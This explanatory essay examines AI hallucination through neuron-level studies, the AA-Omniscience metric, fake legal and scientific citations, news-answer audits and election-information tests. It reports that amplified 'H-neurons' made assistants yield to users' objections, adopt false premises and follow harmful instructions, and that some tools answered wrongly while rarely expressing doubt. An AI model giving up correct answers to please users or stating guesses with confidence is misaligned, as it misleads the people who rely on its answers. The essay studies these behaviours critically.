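*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about pretraining. The team looked for individual neurons, the smallest computing units of a network, whose activity predicts hallucination. For each of six open assistants, they sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups of questions apart from the activity of as few neurons as possible.

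The classifiers used fewer than one neuron in 1,000, yet on new trivia questions they were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. They also usually worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that do not exist. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the selected neurons did worse than random ones on questions about nonexistent things (43.1% against 50.6%).

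Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from zero to three. Greater activity generally made the assistants more likely to accept false premises, adopt misleading statements from the prompt, abandon correct answers when a user objected and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote compliance and that answering without knowledge is one form of it. The intervention supports the link to compliance, but it is less direct evidence about ordinary factual errors, which these four tests mostly do not measure.

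They give two pieces of evidence that the neurons originate in pretraining, neither from an intervention. First, the classifiers trained on the assistants also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, well above chance for all six. Second, post-training changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. If all neurons are ranked from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), a random group would average 0.5. The selected neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, but the averages for the Gemma and Llama models are reported only as above 0.58, which may be a modest difference.

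The neurons therefore existed before post-training and already carried information about errors, but they may not have caused errors in the base model. For example, a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would predict wrong answers both before and after post-training, even if it didn't cause them. Gao and colleagues attribute the neurons to next-token prediction because it rewards fluent text whether or not the text is true, but they did not compare models trained on different tasks.

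A later study, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on how special the neurons are. It repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model. A handful of neurons again predicted errors, very well on biomedical questions but only slightly better than chance on a set of ordinary web queries. But of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection. Repeating the search on resampled data often picked different neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The method seems to pick a few representatives from large groups of neurons that carry much the same signal.

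Cavus and colleagues also switched the selected neurons off. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on trivia and 0.9 on biomedical questions, whereas it should have risen or stayed the same if the neurons simply caused false answers. The researchers count the drop as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, since switching off random neurons in the same layers did not reproduce it. But their scoring treats a refusal as a wrong answer, so the models could have made more mistakes or declined more often. Only an increase in refusals would fit the idea that the neurons push a model to answer. Counting refusals separately would distinguish the two explanations, and running the same test on a base model would show whether the neurons had any such effect before post-training.

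## False answers and citations in deployed systems

A test that counts refusals as wrong answers, as Cavus and colleagues' did, can't show how often a model guesses. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, counts the two separately. In its autumn 2026 results, some leading models guessed on more than half of the questions they couldn't answer correctly, while others hardly ever did. These are finished models, and the products built on them often add web search, hidden instructions and data from outside suppliers, so their errors can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

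### What the "hallucination rate" measures

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the AA-Omniscience benchmark. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The model can't search the web, and it is told in the prompt to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the question calls for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct.

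If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in these four groups, then

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The formula leaves out *c*, the questions the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of its answers were false.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

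Carbon's rate was almost three times Argon's, even though Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and Argon only 48%. Out of 1,000 questions, Argon would answer 480 correctly and about 20 incorrectly, while Carbon would answer 580 correctly and about 45 incorrectly. Carbon's rate was higher because it made more errors and because the rate divides those errors by the number of questions not answered correctly, which was smaller for Carbon.

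The rate can rise even when a model answers more questions correctly and makes no additional errors. Suppose a model answers 500 questions correctly and 100 incorrectly, and abstains on 400. Its rate is 100/500, or 20%, because the denominator includes only incorrect answers and abstentions. If a new version correctly answers 300 of the questions the old one abstained on, and nothing else changes, its rate is 100/200, or 50%.

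The table gives approximate results per 1,000 questions, derived from the accuracies, rates and net scores that Artificial Analysis has published, including those for Claude Fable 5.2 in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
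|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 790 | 120 | 90 | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 650 | 175 | 175 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 580 | 45 | 375 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 480 | 20 | 500 | 4% | 46 |

Fable's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%, because the published figures are rounded. Even so, Fable has both the highest net score and one of the higher hallucination rates. Someone who has just received a definite answer would want to know how often definite answers are wrong. Excluding partially correct answers, this share is about 13% for Fable, 21% for Opus, 7% for Carbon and 4% for Argon.

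The best model depends on how much harm an error does. Fable clearly leads on the net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. With a three-point penalty, Fable and Carbon would be about level. With a nine-point penalty, Carbon would still score above zero, but Fable would score far below it.

### How much depends on choices after pretraining

All of these models began with pretraining, which rewards abstention only where writers tend to abstain. Rates of 4% and 59% suggest that pretraining alone doesn't determine how often a finished model guesses. But the gap alone can't show how much post-training contributed, because the models' training texts also differ and the companies don't publish them.

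A comparison within one model is more informative. The AA-Omniscience v1.1 leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Carbon with a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. If the two settings use the same parameters, as such settings usually do, the difference arose entirely while the model was answering. Changes between versions are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra has 59%, but the newer model, like the invented model above, may have fewer questions left to get wrong.

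A model can have a low hallucination rate without containing much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with relatively little knowledge that seldom guess, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with a search tool, because a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can search for the missing information.

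The best models have since improved greatly. In 2025, only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero, and the highest was 4.8. The highest is now 67. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. These changes lowered most models' scores, so they can't account for the rise.

None of these figures measures how often a typical user gets a false answer. The questions are meant to be answerable only by an expert, and Jackson and colleagues tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. Companies also use "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later that day gave 2%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available model's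 performance.

OpenAI's 2% and Artificial Analysis' 50% for the same model can both be correct. Suppose a model answers 96% of an easier set of questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 2% and abstains on 2%. It has made false statements in 2% of its responses, and its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' formula is 50%.

### Invented cases in court

False citations in court leave a public record, because opponents look them up and judges write about the fake ones. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, with invented quotations. When the other side objected, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more invented citations. The judge fined the lawyers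 and their firm $5,000.

A legal citation has a rigid form, with two parties, a volume, a page and a year. A model learns this form in pretraining, so a citation it invents can look just like a real one. The *Mata* case also shows why asking a model to confirm its own citation is a poor check, since a model that can write a plausible citation can also write a plausible judgment to go with it.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An allegation by the other side isn't normally enough for inclusion. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against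 Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

Part of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and late November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of the cases now listed were decided between those dates. The other 180 or so would be older decisions that Charlotin added late, and he will probably add more from the most recent quarters. A delay of this size could explain much of the small drop between the first two quarters, but probably not the whole decline.

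No one knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from the counts. Use seems to be growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of filings prepared with AI had doubled between the first and third quarters, a fall from 462 cases to 376 would mean the rate per filing had dropped by 59%. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered, but his database can't include invented citations that nobody noticed.

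The database also provides little information about which part of a system failed. For several of the 2023 cases, it lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified", and a court rarely needs to establish whether the tool could search the web. Coverage is uneven too, since American court records are easier to obtain than most. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate count. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that it has reached 100, including suspected as well as confirmed cases.

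A citation can also name a real decision and misstate what the court held. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Software that checks whether a case exists would pass such a brief. Finding the error requires reading the decision, so if such errors are replacing invented cases, the database will probably miss more of them.

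### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers allow a better estimate because their total number is known. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and confirmed 100 invented references in 51 of them.

That is about 1% of the papers. If a typical paper has 40 references, roughly one reference in 2,000 was invented. These papers had passed peer review, so their reviewers either missed the invented references or didn't check. The rate doesn't measure how often a model invents a reference when asked for one, since authors may delete many before submitting, and some authors don't use AI to find references at all. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the problem, although anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

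Kalai and Vempala argue that references rarely appear only once in training data, which suggests that false citations are avoidable. A search engine can usually find the right reference in seconds.

### What web search repairs

Many assistants now search the web before answering. The product turns the user's question into search queries, fetches some of the pages it finds and puts passages from them into the model's context. The model then writes an answer with links. The product gets the addresses from the search engine, so the model only has to copy them, unlike a model trained to name documents from its own pretraining text.

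Search makes up for several weaknesses of pretraining. It can add facts to the context that appeared only once in the training text, or not at all. In Hu and colleagues' test, putting profiles of both scientists in the prompt removed nearly all errors. Search can also supply facts that changed after pretraining ended, and it gives the reader sources to check.

When a model answers from search results, several steps have to go right. If the search finds a page with the right answer 90% of the time, and the model reports such a page correctly 90% of the time, the user gets a correct, supported answer only 81% of the time. All the answers may come with a link, so the user can't tell from the link alone which 19% to distrust.

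Stored knowledge still matters when a model can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand an acronym before it can search for it efficiently, and that a model that misjudges its own knowledge may search unnecessarily and fail to search when it needs to. A model that often hallucinates without tools could therefore also make errors in a product that has them. Models can also make mistakes when reading sources. McKenna and colleagues' models tended to accept an inference when they already rated its conclusion as true, and a model with the same bias might report a familiar claim that the page it is reading doesn't support.

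An AI answer can contain an invented source even when it is generated during a web search. In a recent British case, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent before the High Court. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the reference is understood to have come from an AI response generated during an internet search. The ordinary results on the same page might have shown that no such case existed.

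### Audits of news answers

Two audits from 2025 measured how often links fail. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each of 200 news articles by 20 publishers. They asked the tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

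The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, even though it had access to search. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, and it never declined to answer. Identifying an article from an excerpt is an unusual request, so these error rates probably don't apply to ordinary questions.

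*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, used questions closer to those people ask. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions.

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Serious problem with sources | 31% |
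| Major problem with accuracy | 20% |

Problems with sources, such as missing sources and links to pages that didn't support the claim, were more common than problems with accuracy. A true answer can therefore have a bad citation, which the reader discovers only by opening the link. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. Google's models now have the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, but that test doesn't require sources, so the rates don't show whether Google's products cite better.

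The broadcasters have an interest in how assistants treat their work, and deciding whether a problem is "significant" takes judgement. Both audits also tested products that their makers have since replaced.

### Voting before the 2026 midterms

Questions about voting are hard for a model without search because deadlines and rules differ between states and change between elections. The training text may contain more pages about past elections than about the next one, so an outdated rule can be the most probable answer even if every page was correct when it was published.

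McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The share was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged between 7% and 8%, and Claude and Copilot together made more than half of the errors.

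Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Such tests are hard to interpret because the same model can give a voter different answers depending on whether the product uses search, which instructions it adds and which partners supply its data.

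OpenAI, for example, chose to add data. It announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would show voting and registration information from the organisation Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. Neither change requires retraining the model. Fewer errors in a later test would be evidence that the product has improved, but the model's own knowledge of election rules may be no better than before.

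States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI before the midterms on common questions about registration, polling places and mail voting. It found that accuracy was improving, but that answers were often incomplete and inconsistent, and that the systems often relied on crowdsourced websites rather than official sources. A page that anyone can edit may give the right deadline today, but voters have less reason to trust it than the election office's own page.

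McQue's report cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. That is about a fifth of all adults, so wrong answers could reach many people even if the error rate is small. It is unknown how many voters acted on a wrong answer.

### How readers judge fluent errors

A false answer does more harm when the reader does not notice it. People who are unsure often hesitate or write clumsily, which warns the reader. Pretraining teaches a model to write fluently even about facts it has not learned, so its style gives the reader much less warning.

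In a 2026 study by researchers at Radboud University, people rated a fluent chatbot that made errors about as credible as a curt one that was accurate. They may have noticed some of the errors and still given the fluent chatbot credit for its manner, so the similar ratings don't prove that they missed the errors. Either way, a company that judged its chatbot by users' impressions would have seen little benefit in making it more accurate. Preference training relies on similar impressions when the raters don't check the facts.

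Experts notice at least some errors. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* (2025) includes a small survey of clinicians who use AI tools. About 92% said they had come across medical hallucinations, and about 85% thought these could harm patients.

The first figure sounds like a very high error rate, but it counts people who have seen at least one error. Suppose that each clinician has read 500 AI answers and that one answer in 200 contains an error the clinician recognises. The share of clinicians who have seen at least one is

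$$1-0.995^{500}\approx 0.918.$$

An error rate of half a percent would thus be enough to produce the survey's result, as would a much higher rate if the clinicians had read fewer answers. The survey also omits the hallucinations that clinicians believed, which are the ones most likely to reach a patient.
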